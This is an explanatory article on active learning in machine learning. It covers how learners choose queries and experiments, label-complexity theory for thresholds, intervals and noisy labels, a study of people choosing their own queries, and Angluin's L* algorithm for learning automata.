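# Active learning, in which a machine chooses its own training queries and experiments

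## What it means for a learner to choose its own queries

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning program picks the examples it trains on. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect a set of examples, attach to each one the answer they want the program to reproduce (its label), and give the program the whole set. The program, called a passive learner, then fits a rule that turns inputs into labels. An active learner starts with few labels, or none, and uses what it has learned so far to decide which label to request next. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines the term broadly, to cover any learner that has some control over the inputs it trains on. Choosing can be as simple as computing a score for each candidate and requesting the label of the one with the highest score.

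Letting a learner choose its own queries is meant to reduce the work of labeling. Some labels take almost no effort to collect, such as the spam flags that people put on their own email, but others take a lot of time or expertise, even when the raw data is plentiful. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking the individual sounds in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. It also reports that marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a doctorate.

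Hospital archives likewise hold thousands of chest X-rays, but a specialist needs time to grade the severity of each one. Gabriel, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays*, used images from 963 COVID-19 patients. At least three cardiothoracic radiologists graded each image as normal, moderate or severe, and the median grade became its label. For a passive learner, the radiologists would grade the whole training set, or a random part of it, before training began. The active learner started with a neural network trained on 25 randomly chosen labelled images per class. It then repeatedly scored the remaining images, requested 20 more labels and retrained from scratch. On the easier task of separating normal from abnormal lungs, requesting labels for the images on which the network was least confident matched the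 accuracy of training on the full set after a median of 9.24% of the training images, compared with 17.87% for random selection. The difference, over ten runs, is only suggestive (p = 0.061).

In that study, the grades already existed, and the experimenters released them as the network requested them, so no radiologist had to respond live. This is a cheap and fair way to compare methods, but it leaves out the effects of a live specialist's delays, fatigue and changes of mind.

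### The loop

Nearly every system in the field runs some version of the following cycle.

1. Fit a model to the labels in hand.
2. Score the candidates. An acquisition function $a(x)$ gives each candidate input $x$ a number for how useful its label would be. For a two-class problem, one simple choice is how close the model's predicted probability lies to one half.
3. Query the oracle, meaning whoever or whatever supplies answers, about the top scorer, $x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$, or about the top few.
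4. Add the answer $y^*$ to the training set, as the new pair $(x^*, y^*)$.
5. Go back to step 1, or stop.

Steps 1 and 4 are ordinary supervised learning, and active learning adds steps 2 and 3. The first pass needs some help because a model with no data has no basis for scoring. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) started each run with three known members of the target category. They warn that without a reasonable starting model, the program may make many more or less random requests before it finds its first example of a rare class.

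Deciding when to stop is less clear-cut than the list suggests. Lewis and Gale's loop runs for as long as the teacher is willing to label. Settles reviews several rules for detecting when further labels have stopped helping, but says that in his experience money or some other outside limit usually ends the process first. Gabriel and colleagues stopped once the network matched one trained on every label, a rule that requires having every label already.

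Because the learner uses what it learned from earlier queries to choose new ones, its training set is no longer a random sample of the world. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan point out in *Active Learning with Statistical Models* that the distribution of the training data may differ substantially from that of the data on which the learner has to perform.

### The basic terms

In much of the theory, the oracle is always right, as its name suggests. In practice, it may be a person, another model, a program, a simulator or a laboratory instrument. In the X-ray study, it was the median of the answers from a panel whose members agreed well but not perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect).

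The hypothesis class $H$ is the set of rules from which the learner picks its answer. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner illustrate it with rectangles in the plane whose sides are parallel to the axes. Each rectangle is one hypothesis, which labels points inside it positive and points outside it negative. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the connection weights gives one hypothesis, though many settings may give the same one.

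The version space is the part of the hypothesis class that still agrees with every label seen so far:

$$V_m = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m\}.$$

Suppose the hypotheses are rectangles, and the labels so far are positive at (2, 2) and (4, 3) and negative at (7, 3). Any rectangle that fits these labels must contain (3, 2.5), so the label there must be positive. The label at (8, 3) must be negative, since a rectangle containing both (4, 3) and (8, 3) would also contain the negative point at (7, 3). Querying either point would waste a label. But some of the fitting rectangles contain (5, 3) and others don't, so a query there will rule some of them out whatever the answer.

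Cohn, Atlas and Ladner call the set of points on which hypotheses in the version space still disagree the region of uncertainty. A random input lands in this region with probability $\alpha$, which for a passive learner is the chance that the next label rules out at least one hypothesis. As learning goes on, $\alpha$ shrinks, and more of the labels only confirm what earlier ones implied. This is the basic argument for letting a learner choose its queries. It assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class and that the oracle never errs. One wrong label can permanently remove the true rule from the version space. For realistic models, the region is also very hard to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

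Label complexity is the number of labels a method needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. If $t$ is the true rule and inputs come from a distribution $P$, the error of a hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \neq t(x)],$$

and the label complexity is the smallest number of labels after which the method's chosen hypothesis has error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Two features of this definition matter later. The error is an average over inputs as they naturally occur, however odd the selection of inputs the learner asked about. And only labels count towards the total, so a method may look through a million unlabelled inputs for free.

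Choosing queries helps if the learner does better than the random baseline, which is the same model with the same number of labels but with its queries drawn at random. In a small example of Settles's, a classifier separating baseball from hockey messages reached 81% accuracy with labels for 30 messages it chose and 73% with labels for 30 random ones. Active methods can also do worse than the baseline. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, warn that in medical imaging the wrong selection strategy can raise the cost of a project.

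Random sampling is a weak baseline when the class of interest is rare. If one text in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will include no members of it about 61% of the time ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). Lewis and Gale allowed for this by starting both the random and the active runs with three known members of the category.

### Three ways of posing a query

A learner can construct the input it asks about. This is the oldest setting in the machine-learning literature, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) gave it its standard form, the membership query. The learner picks any element of the input space, and an oracle replies whether it belongs to the unknown set. In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner may ask about any pair it can write down, including pairs that have never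 come up in a game.

Angluin also defined the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and the oracle replies either "correct" or with a counterexample. If the learner proposed that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, the oracle might return a pair of twos facing a pair of jacks. Settles sees few practical uses for equivalence queries, because for most real problems the oracle does not know, or cannot give, an exact description of the right rule. If it could, he adds, people could program the rule by hand and would not need machine learning.

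Constructing queries gives the learner the most freedom, but the oracle must be able to understand them. Angluin noted that a program might have difficulty generating the simulated X-ray needed for a question about tumours.

Alternatively, the inputs can come from the real source. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner observed that getting a labelled example involves drawing an input and then finding its label, and that often only the second step is difficult. In their example, speech recordings are plentiful but transcribing them is laborious. Their scheme, selective sampling, has the learner accept or reject each input as it arrives and request labels only for those it accepts. The learner may accept an input if it falls in the region of uncertainty or if its score exceeds a threshold, or it may accept inputs at random, with a higher probability for higher scores. It must decide on each input before seeing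 the next. Selective sampling suits devices with little memory or processing power.

In pool-based sampling, the learner starts with a collection of unlabelled inputs and can rank them all before choosing which to query. Lewis and Gale's pool held 319,463 newswire headlines, and in each of 249 rounds their program picked four whose estimated probability of belonging to the category was close to one half. The X-ray study worked the same way on a smaller scale. According to Settles, pools are by far the most common setting in applied work. They are popular because every query is a real input that a person can recognise, and because the learner can compare candidates with one another. The drawback is that the learner must score the pool again in each round.

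Recent work combines the settings. In *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an image-generating model to create synthetic ultrasound images that should be informative. The system then finds the real unlabelled scans that most resemble each synthetic image, and specialists label only those real scans.

### Neighbouring subjects and origins

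Semi-supervised learning also uses unlabelled data, but it typically treats the model's most confident guesses as labels, whereas an active learner typically asks about the least confident ones. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, and the payoffs it collects along the way usually count towards the result. In active learning, only what the learner knows at the end counts. The two overlap in "pure exploration" problems. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, 2012) analyses one in which a learner uses a fixed budget of tests to find the most accurate of several models. Reinforcement learning trains a program to act so as to collect reward, which may arrive many steps after the action that produced it. Exploration there is a means of collecting more reward, whereas in active learning it is the whole task.

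The idea of choosing data well is older than machine learning. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) trace it from Ronald Fisher's work on agricultural trials, through Abraham Wald's 1943 definition of the efficiency of a design, to Dennis Lindley's 1956 proposal, the basis for today's practice of judging an experiment by the information it is expected to yield. In the 1980s, Angluin and other computer scientists took a different approach, asking which kinds of questions are enough to identify an unknown rule exactly. Selective sampling followed around 1990. In 1994, Lewis and Gale named the policy of querying where the model is least sure "uncertainty sampling". Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan then connected the two lines of work by adopting the statisticians' criterion of choosing the query expected to most reduce the variance of the learner's predictions, averaged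 over the inputs it will face.

### Why an experiment is a query

That borrowing worked because the two problems have the same form. The learner selects an $x$, something outside the learner returns a $y$, and the pair is added to the data. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan remark that $x$ may be called a query, an experiment or an action depending on the field. The learner is requesting a label if $x$ is an X-ray and $y$ is a radiologist's grade, and running a chemistry experiment if $x$ is a temperature and a mixture of reagents and $y$ is the measured yield. The model, the acquisition function and the loop carry over from labeling to experiments, although $y$ is then often a noisy number instead of a category. Huan and colleagues use the word "experiment" just as broadly, to include running an expensive simulation or placing a network of sensors.

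Laboratories suit the oldest form of query, the membership query, rather well. A person may be unable to label an artificial scan, but an instrument returns a reading for any sample that someone can prepare. The "robot scientist" of Ross King and colleagues was automated equipment that ran yeast experiments, and Settles classes it as a membership-query learner. Each input it constructed was a yeast mutant together with a growth medium, and the label was whether the mutant thrived.

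Choosing experiments differs in practice from choosing examples to label. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan mention industrial settings where one data point takes days and costs thousands of dollars, so a wasted query matters much more than it would when labelling headlines. An experiment also uses up materials and has physical effects, while grading a scan leaves it unchanged. The goal may differ too. Someone running a steel mill may want only the setting that produces the most steel, not a model that predicts output accurately at every setting. Bayesian optimisation serves this narrower aim by using a probabilistic model to choose experiments that help find the best design. It follows the same five steps, but its acquisition function gives higher scores to inputs that might turn out to be the best, so it can leave the rest of the range largely unexplored.

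## When choosing queries saves labels and when it cannot

Active learning can be applied to any labelling problem, but on some problems it saves almost no labels. How much it can save depends mainly on what the learner has to find, so it makes sense to work this out before choosing an acquisition function or hiring annotators. Of two small problems about points on a line, one allows large savings and the other almost none.

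### Finding a threshold

Suppose every input is a number, labelled positive if it is at or above an unknown cut-off $t$ and negative if it is below. The hypothesis class is the set of all possible cut-offs.

A passive learner takes $m$ random labelled points and returns the smallest positive one as its cut-off. It then errs only on inputs between $t$ and that point. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if all $m$ points missed the stretch just above $t$ that holds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the probability of that is

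$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $m = \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For error 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is $\ln(20)/0.01$, or about 300 random labels.

An active learner can draw the same 300 points without labels and sort them. The hidden labels must be a run of negatives followed by a run of positives, so there are 301 possible arrangements. The learner requests the label of the middle point. If it is positive, the change happens at or below that point, and if not, above it. Each answer removes about half of the remaining arrangements, and since $2^9 = 512$ is more than 301, nine labels are always enough. The learner then knows all 300 labels and returns the same rule as the passive learner.

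To reach an error of 0.001, the passive learner needs about 3,000 labels and the active learner needs 12. In general, the number of labels needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$ for the passive learner and as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the active learner, a difference known as an exponential saving. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which active learning reduces a million labels to about 20.

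### Finding an interval, and the trouble with rare classes

Now suppose that the positives fill an unknown interval of length 0.01 between 0 and 1, and that the data are spread evenly. In binary search, the learner uses each answer to decide which way to move. But here a negative answer at 0.5 rules out only the intervals that contain 0.5, so the positives could still be on either side.

The learner must first query a point inside the interval. A random probe hits it one time in a hundred, so a hit takes 100 probes on average, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes 299. Constructing the queries helps only a little, because probes spaced 0.01 apart are certain to hit but in the worst case the learner needs about 100 of them. After a hit, ten more labels bring the error below 0.001. Each end of the interval lies between the hit and a neighbouring probe 0.01 away, and the learner halves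 that gap five times on each side.

Wang and Dughmi (2026) state the general version in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. If any one of $n$ points might be the only positive, a learner must in the worst case check a number of them proportional to $n$, whether it draws its queries from a pool or constructs them.

However, a rule that calls everything negative has an error of only 0.01, so a learner with that target error could skip the search and request no labels. The search becomes necessary when the target error is smaller than the interval, or when the user mainly cares about the positives, as is common with rare classes. For example, a tumour screening program can have excellent average accuracy without ever finding a tumour.

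If a fraction $p$ of the pool belongs to the class of interest, and the inputs can't be used to tell which ones, finding the first positive takes about $1/p$ labels whatever the acquisition function. For a class that makes up one input in a thousand, that is about a thousand labels before active learning starts to save any. Information from elsewhere, such as Lewis and Gale's three known starting examples, can avoid this search. The unlabelled data may also help. Dasgupta describes methods that first sort the pool into clusters and then request a few labels from each. These methods can find a rare class quickly if its members form their own cluster, but clustering doesn't help if they are scattered among the negatives.

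### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

Binary search works because the points have an order. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's selective sampling, usually called CAL, applies the same idea to any hypothesis class. Dasgupta's version requests the label of every input in the region of uncertainty, which later work calls the region of disagreement.

1. Start with the whole hypothesis class as the version space.
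2. Take the next unlabelled input.
3. Check whether any two hypotheses in the version space give it different labels.
4. If they do, request the label and discard every hypothesis that got it wrong.
5. If they all agree, record the label they agree on without requesting it. It must be correct, because the true rule is one of them.
6. Go back to step 2.

The version space may contain infinitely many hypotheses, so the learner can't check them one by one in step 3. Dasgupta's solution needs only an ordinary training program that always finds a hypothesis fitting the data if one exists. The learner adds the new input to its data with a positive label and tries to fit all the data, then repeats this with a negative label instead. If both attempts succeed, the hypotheses disagree and the label is worth requesting. If only one succeeds, the learner can infer the label without requesting it.

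CAL requests any label that it cannot work out for itself, without trying to find the most informative input, so Dasgupta calls it "mellow". In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) describes this approach as the least one can expect of a reasonable active learner.

On the threshold problem, it does nearly as well as binary search. The $k$-th input falls in the region of disagreement only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier input on its side, which happens with probability at most $2/k$. For 300 inputs with the cut-off in the middle of the data, the exact probabilities add up to an average of about 11 label requests. Binary search needs nine, but it requires all 300 points in advance.

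### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels CAL saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient to measure this. Let $h^*$ be the true rule, let $B(h^*, r)$ be the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs, and let $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$ be the region of disagreement of a set of hypotheses $V$. Then

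$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{\Pr[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}.$$

If the hypotheses with error up to $r$ all make their mistakes in the same place, the region of disagreement is not much larger than $r$ and $\theta$ is small, but the region can be far larger if each makes its mistakes in a different place.

For thresholds, a cut-off has error at most $r$ when at most a fraction $r$ of the data lies between it and $t$. These cut-offs can fall on either side of $t$, so the region where they disagree holds a fraction $2r$ of the data, and $\theta = 2$.

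When $r$ is slightly above 0.01, $B(h^*, r)$ includes tiny intervals everywhere on the line, because each differs from the true interval of length 0.01 on barely more than 0.01 of the inputs. The region of disagreement is then the whole line, so $\theta$ is at least $1/0.01 = 100$, consistent with the hundred or so probes needed to find the interval. When $r$ is below 0.01, every interval in $B(h^*, r)$ overlaps the true one, and the region of disagreement has mass at most $4r$. As Dasgupta points out, learning therefore has a potentially slow first phase and a fast second phase in which the coefficient is effectively 4.

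The coefficient gives a bound on CAL's label complexity:

$$L(\varepsilon) \le \tilde O\!\left(\theta\, d \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. A passive learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labels.

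Hanneke's *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) proves the bound by showing that about $\theta d$ requests are enough to halve the region of disagreement. Suppose the region currently has mass $\Delta$. CAL requests labels for random draws from this region. By the usual theory of passive learning, about $\theta d$ of these labels rule out every hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction $1/(2\theta)$ of the region, or $\Delta/(2\theta)$ of all inputs. By the definition of $\theta$, the remaining hypotheses disagree on a region of mass at most $\theta \cdot \Delta/(2\theta) = \Delta/2$. After $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings, the region has mass at most $\varepsilon$, so no remaining hypothesis can have an error larger than $\varepsilon$.

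### Beyond the line

The disagreement coefficient depends on the data distribution and the true rule, neither of which the learner knows. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) instead analyzes the worst case, using a quantity called the star number, $s$. This is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains some starting hypothesis and, for each point, another hypothesis that changes the label of that point and no other in the set. Without noise, a pool-based learner needs at least on the order of $\min(s, 1/\varepsilon)$ labels to reach error rate $\varepsilon$ on the hardest problem in the class, and about $s \log(1/\varepsilon)$ are enough. So a learner can guarantee exponential savings for every distribution only if the star number is finite.

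The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. If the learner knows that the interval has length at least $w$, the star number drops to about $2/w$, or roughly 200 for $w = 0.01$. Knowing that positive examples aren't vanishingly rare therefore limits the search, though it can still be long.

The star number is also infinite for straight lines that separate positives from negatives in a plane. If a pool consists of $n$ points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a pool-based learner must again check points one at a time. Wang and Dughmi show that a learner that constructs its queries needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. For example, it can query points on a much larger circle around the first. A line that barely crosses the small circle cuts the large one almost in half, so a handful of queries on the large circle will find a positive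 and a negative. Two binary searches along the large circle then find the two points where the line crosses it, and these determine the line. This doesn't work for intervals, because querying outside the data doesn't make a short interval easier to find.

A big enough pool can sometimes replace constructed queries. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies separating lines and planes that pass through the origin, where only an input's direction affects its label. A pool is sufficient if no plane through the origin holds a positive share of the data and every range of directions, or its mirror image, has some chance of appearing. The learner can then find a real input close enough to any query it would construct, and in $n$ dimensions it needs on the order of $n \log^3 n \,\log(n/\varepsilon\delta)$ labels. If either condition fails, a pool-based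 learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels for some distributions, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

The pool may have to be enormous, though. Sharma proves that in three or more dimensions, for any limit on unlabelled examples fixed in advance, some distribution meets both conditions and still forces the learner to request on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Sharma also cites an earlier lower bound of order $n/(\varepsilon \log m)$ for a pool of $m$ points, which applies to separators that need not pass through the origin and data from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Halving this bound requires squaring the size of the pool. The theory therefore relies heavily on the usual assumption that unlabelled data cost nothing.

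These results concern the hardest rule in each class, and the outlook for any particular rule is better. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke proves that, without noise, a general procedure can convert any passive method for a class of finite VC dimension into an active one. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the active version eventually needs fewer labels for every rule and distribution, apart from trivial cases. This doesn't contradict the interval example, because it counts only the labels needed to reach a good rule, not those needed to confirm that it is good. If the true interval is empty, a learner that starts by guessing "all negative" is right without any labels, but it still needs about 1,000 labels to rule out an interval of length 0.001. Someone paying for labels and deciding when to stop usually needs the confirming labels too.

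### How noise reduces the saving

The results so far assume that every label is correct and that some hypothesis fits all of them. Real data rarely meet either assumption. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best hypothesis in the class (loosely, the noise rate), and let $\varepsilon$ now be the excess error, meaning how much worse than $\nu$ the learner's result may be. Dasgupta gives lower bounds on the number of labels that any method needs on the hardest distributions:

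$$\text{active: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{passive: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d\nu}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

If $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the active learner needs $(0.1/0.01)^2 = 100$ labels and the passive learner needs $0.1/0.01^2 = 1{,}000$, leaving out $d$ and the constants. Choosing queries therefore saves a factor of $1/\nu = 10$. Tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises the label counts to 10,000 and 100,000, so the ratio stays at ten. In the noise-free threshold problem, the same tightening raised the active learner's count from 9 to 12 and the passive learner's from 300 to 3,000. Noise has reduced an exponential saving to a constant factor. Because the formulas leave out constants, the factor of ten is only a guide to the scale of the saving.

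To see where the two formulas come from, suppose all the noise is in one region that holds a fraction $2\nu$ of the inputs, where labels are almost coin flips, correct with probability $1/2 + \gamma$. The learner needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ labels from that region to tell which label is more common, however it chooses them. Getting it wrong adds $2\gamma \cdot 2\nu = 4\gamma\nu$ to the error. To keep the added error below $\varepsilon$, the learner must therefore be able to detect a $\gamma$ of about $\varepsilon/(4\nu)$, which takes on the order of $(\nu/\varepsilon)^2$ labels. An active learner can make all its queries in the region. Only a fraction $2\nu$ of a passive learner's sample falls there, so it needs $1/(2\nu)$ times as many labels, or on the order of $\nu/\varepsilon^2$.

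If $\nu$ is well below $\varepsilon$, these terms are negligible and the exponential saving returns. A learner that only needs to be roughly right can therefore save many labels by choosing its queries, even when the labels are somewhat noisy.

Where the noise falls also matters. If each label is wrong with the same probability $\beta$ at every input, Hanneke and Yang's upper bound for classes with a finite star number grows by a factor of only $1/(1-2\beta)^2$, apart from logarithms. This factor is about 1.6 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 25 for $\beta = 0.4$, and the bound still grows only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So a threshold learner with 10% of its labels flipped at random keeps its exponential saving. It loses that saving if the errors are concentrated near the cut-off, because its region of disagreement then gets noisier as it shrinks. Human annotators' errors are probably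 closer to this second case, since people are more likely to mislabel borderline inputs than obvious ones.

A single wrong label can make CAL discard the best hypothesis. DHM, a later algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, instead keeps every hypothesis whose error on the labels so far is within some margin of the lowest. Dasgupta ran it on a simulated stream of 500 inputs with ten features each, where the best separator had 5% error. DHM requested fewer than 70 labels, and after 50 it had reached an error that a passive learner needed about 500 to match. But it had no advantage until the error was down to about 8%, within three percentage points of the best separator's. The test also favored DHM because Dasgupta set the margin using the true answer, which no real learner would have.

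### What later theory changes

Until recently, the general upper bounds for noisy problems multiplied the $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity. With $\theta = 100$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that comes to $10{,}000\,d$ labels, ten times the passive figure, so the bounds guaranteed no gain for such a problem. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes the extra factor from the leading term, which dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. The new leading term is always smaller than the passive one, by a factor proportional to the error of the best hypothesis. Every hypothesis class, including those with an infinite star number, therefore benefits from active learning when no hypothesis fits the data perfectly.

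With noisy labels and a demanding target, a well-designed active learner should therefore need fewer labels than random selection, whatever its hypothesis class. The saving is only a constant factor, roughly ten if the best hypothesis has 10% error and three if it has 30%. The labels needed to find a rare interval must still be counted in the remaining terms, since the interval problem is just as hard with a little noise as with none. The theorem is about a new algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that a popular heuristic such as uncertainty sampling will beat random selection.

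A learner can also save labels if it is allowed to abstain. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the classifier decline to answer on inputs whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. In the worst case for noise, a learner that must always answer uses nearly all of its labels working out which label is more likely for these inputs. A learner that can abstain needs exponentially fewer labels than either a passive learner or an active learner that must always answer. The algorithm is guaranteed to abstain only on these inputs. Abstention suits settings like radiology, where a program can pass difficult scans to a specialist, but it is less useful where every input needs an automatic decision.

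### How much people gain from choosing

The threshold problem is simple enough to give to people. *Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which 33 university students saw computer-generated shapes that varied gradually from spiky to smooth. The students were told that the shapes were alien eggs, and that spiky ones mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds. Their task was to find the shape at which the switch occurred. Thirteen students saw random eggs, 14 scrolled through the shapes and chose which egg to hatch next, and six watched eggs chosen by an active learning algorithm. Each student did five sessions of 45 eggs, one for each noise level, and guessed the boundary after every third egg. The noise level, which was the probability that an egg hatched the wrong animal, was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4.

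When there was little noise, the students who chose their own eggs made clearly better guesses than those who saw random ones, and they kept their lead to the end of the session. The lead shrank as the noise increased and was gone at a noise level of 0.4. The choosers' average error fell roughly exponentially, as the theory predicts for active learning, but much more slowly than a good algorithm's would. The table converts the decay rates that Castro and colleagues report into the number of queries needed to halve the error.

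| Noise level | Queries to halve the error, students who chose | Queries to halve the error, theoretical bound for an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 13 |
| 0.4 | about 140 | about 140 |

The first row makes people look worse than they were. The shapes came in steps of about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect bisection reaches that resolution in about eight queries, after which even a flawless player could not have kept halving the error. The students also had trouble distinguishing shapes less than about 0.06 apart, so some of the shortfall may come from eyesight rather than poor choices.

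Hardly any learning took place at the noise level in the last row, so the apparent match there isn't a success either. Castro and colleagues say theory predicts some benefit from choosing queries at every noise level, and they leave open why people lose it. But at a noise level of 0.4, the theoretical upper bound on an active learner's error is still above 1 after 45 queries, so the bound guarantees nothing for a session that short.

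The students who watched the algorithm's choices did about as well as those who chose for themselves at low noise and substantially better at high noise. Almost all of them had noticed that the algorithm's eggs were closing in on the boundary, and they placed their guess at or near the latest egg. Castro and colleagues doubt that these students were learning the boundary, and they leave open whether a machine's choices can help people learn.

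## Choosing the kind of question and who answers it

A learner that constructs its queries can need far fewer labels than one that picks from a pool, for example when learning a separating line in a plane. But constructing queries doesn't show the learner which inputs are common. A learner can use bisection to place a cut-off within a thousandth of the true one and still be wrong about half of all inputs, if half of them fall between the two cut-offs. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) cites a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that, for many hypothesis classes, constructed queries (also called membership queries) therefore do little to reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

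The difficulty goes away if the learner can also see many real, unlabelled inputs. It also goes away if the learner has to identify the rule exactly, because then it doesn't matter which inputs are common. Angluin's best-known algorithm, $L^*$, is designed to do this.

### Learning a machine exactly

Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced $L^*$, an algorithm for learning finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, may change state after each one, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The learner knows the symbols but can't see the states. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string (a membership query) or propose a complete automaton (an equivalence query).

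$L^*$ identifies each state by a string that leads to it. It tells two states apart by finding an ending that the machine accepts from one and rejects from the other. It records the answers to its queries in an observation table, which has a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. Each entry shows whether the machine accepts that beginning followed by that ending. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states.

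Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, describe a streamlined version of the algorithm.

1. Start with the empty string as the only known state and the only ending.
2. Use membership queries to fill in the rows for every known state and for every known state followed by one more symbol.
3. If one of these longer strings has a row that matches no known state, it leads to a new state. Add it to the known states and return to step 2.
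4. Otherwise, every symbol leads from a known state to a known state, so the table describes a complete automaton. Propose it in an equivalence query.
5. If the oracle returns a counterexample, take from it an ending that separates two strings the table had treated as equivalent. Add this ending as a column and return to step 2.

Suppose the hidden machine reads strings of *a*'s and *b*'s and accepts those with an even number of *a*'s. The learner first asks whether it accepts the empty string (yes), *a* (no) and *b* (yes). The row for *a* matches no known state, so the learner adds *a* as a second state and completes the table by asking about *aa* (yes) and *ab* (no).

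| String | Accepted? | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | the starting state, "even" |
| *a* | no | a new state, "odd" |
| *b* | yes | *b* leads from "even" back to "even" |
| *aa* | yes | *a* leads from "odd" to "even" |
| *ab* | no | *b* leads from "odd" back to "odd" |

The learner proposes this two-state automaton, and the oracle confirms that it is correct. The learner has used five membership queries and one equivalence query to determine the label of every possible string.

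This run needed no counterexample. D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, works through a harder case, in which the machine accepts only strings with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s. The machine rejects both *a* and *b*, so the learner wrongly treats them as leading to the same state. The oracle might return *bb*, which the machine accepts and the proposed automaton rejects. To find the mistake, the learner replaces the first *b* with *a* and looks up *ab*. The machine rejects *ab* but accepts *bb*, so the ending *b* distinguishes the states they lead to after the first letter. The learner can use binary search to find where to split a long counterexample. D'Souza's run, which uses Angluin's original version, reaches the correct four-state machine on its third equivalence query.

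Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning a machine with $n$ states takes at most $n$ equivalence queries. With $k$ symbols, the streamlined table has at most $n + kn$ rows and $n$ columns, or $(k+1)n^2$ entries. For 100 states and two symbols, that is at most 30,000 membership queries, plus a few for each counterexample, compared with more than a million possible strings of length 20 alone.

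An efficient learner doesn't get the same results from random examples, more because of the computation required than the number of labels. There are at most $100^{200} \cdot 2^{100}$ automata with 100 states and two symbols, so by a standard bound, about 100,000 random labels are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every such automaton that fits the labels has at most 1% error. But finding the smallest automaton that fits a given sample is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) notes that, under several assumptions, automata are hard to learn from random examples even approximately. In $L^*$, the learner chooses strings that expose the states one by one, so it never has to search through all possible machines.

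Membership queries alone aren't enough either. If a lock opens for only one of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, the learner has to search for that string just as it would for a single hidden positive. Equivalence queries avoid this search because the oracle finds the rare case for the learner. When the learner proposes a machine that rejects every string, the only counterexample the oracle can return is the combination.

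Few real oracles can do that. Angluin's substitute is to test each proposed hypothesis on random labelled examples and treat any disagreement as the counterexample. The $i$-th hypothesis must agree with

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

of them. For 1% error and 95% confidence, the first hypothesis faces 369 tests and the third 508. The result is then only probably and approximately correct, and a learner facing the lock would probably conclude that it never opens.

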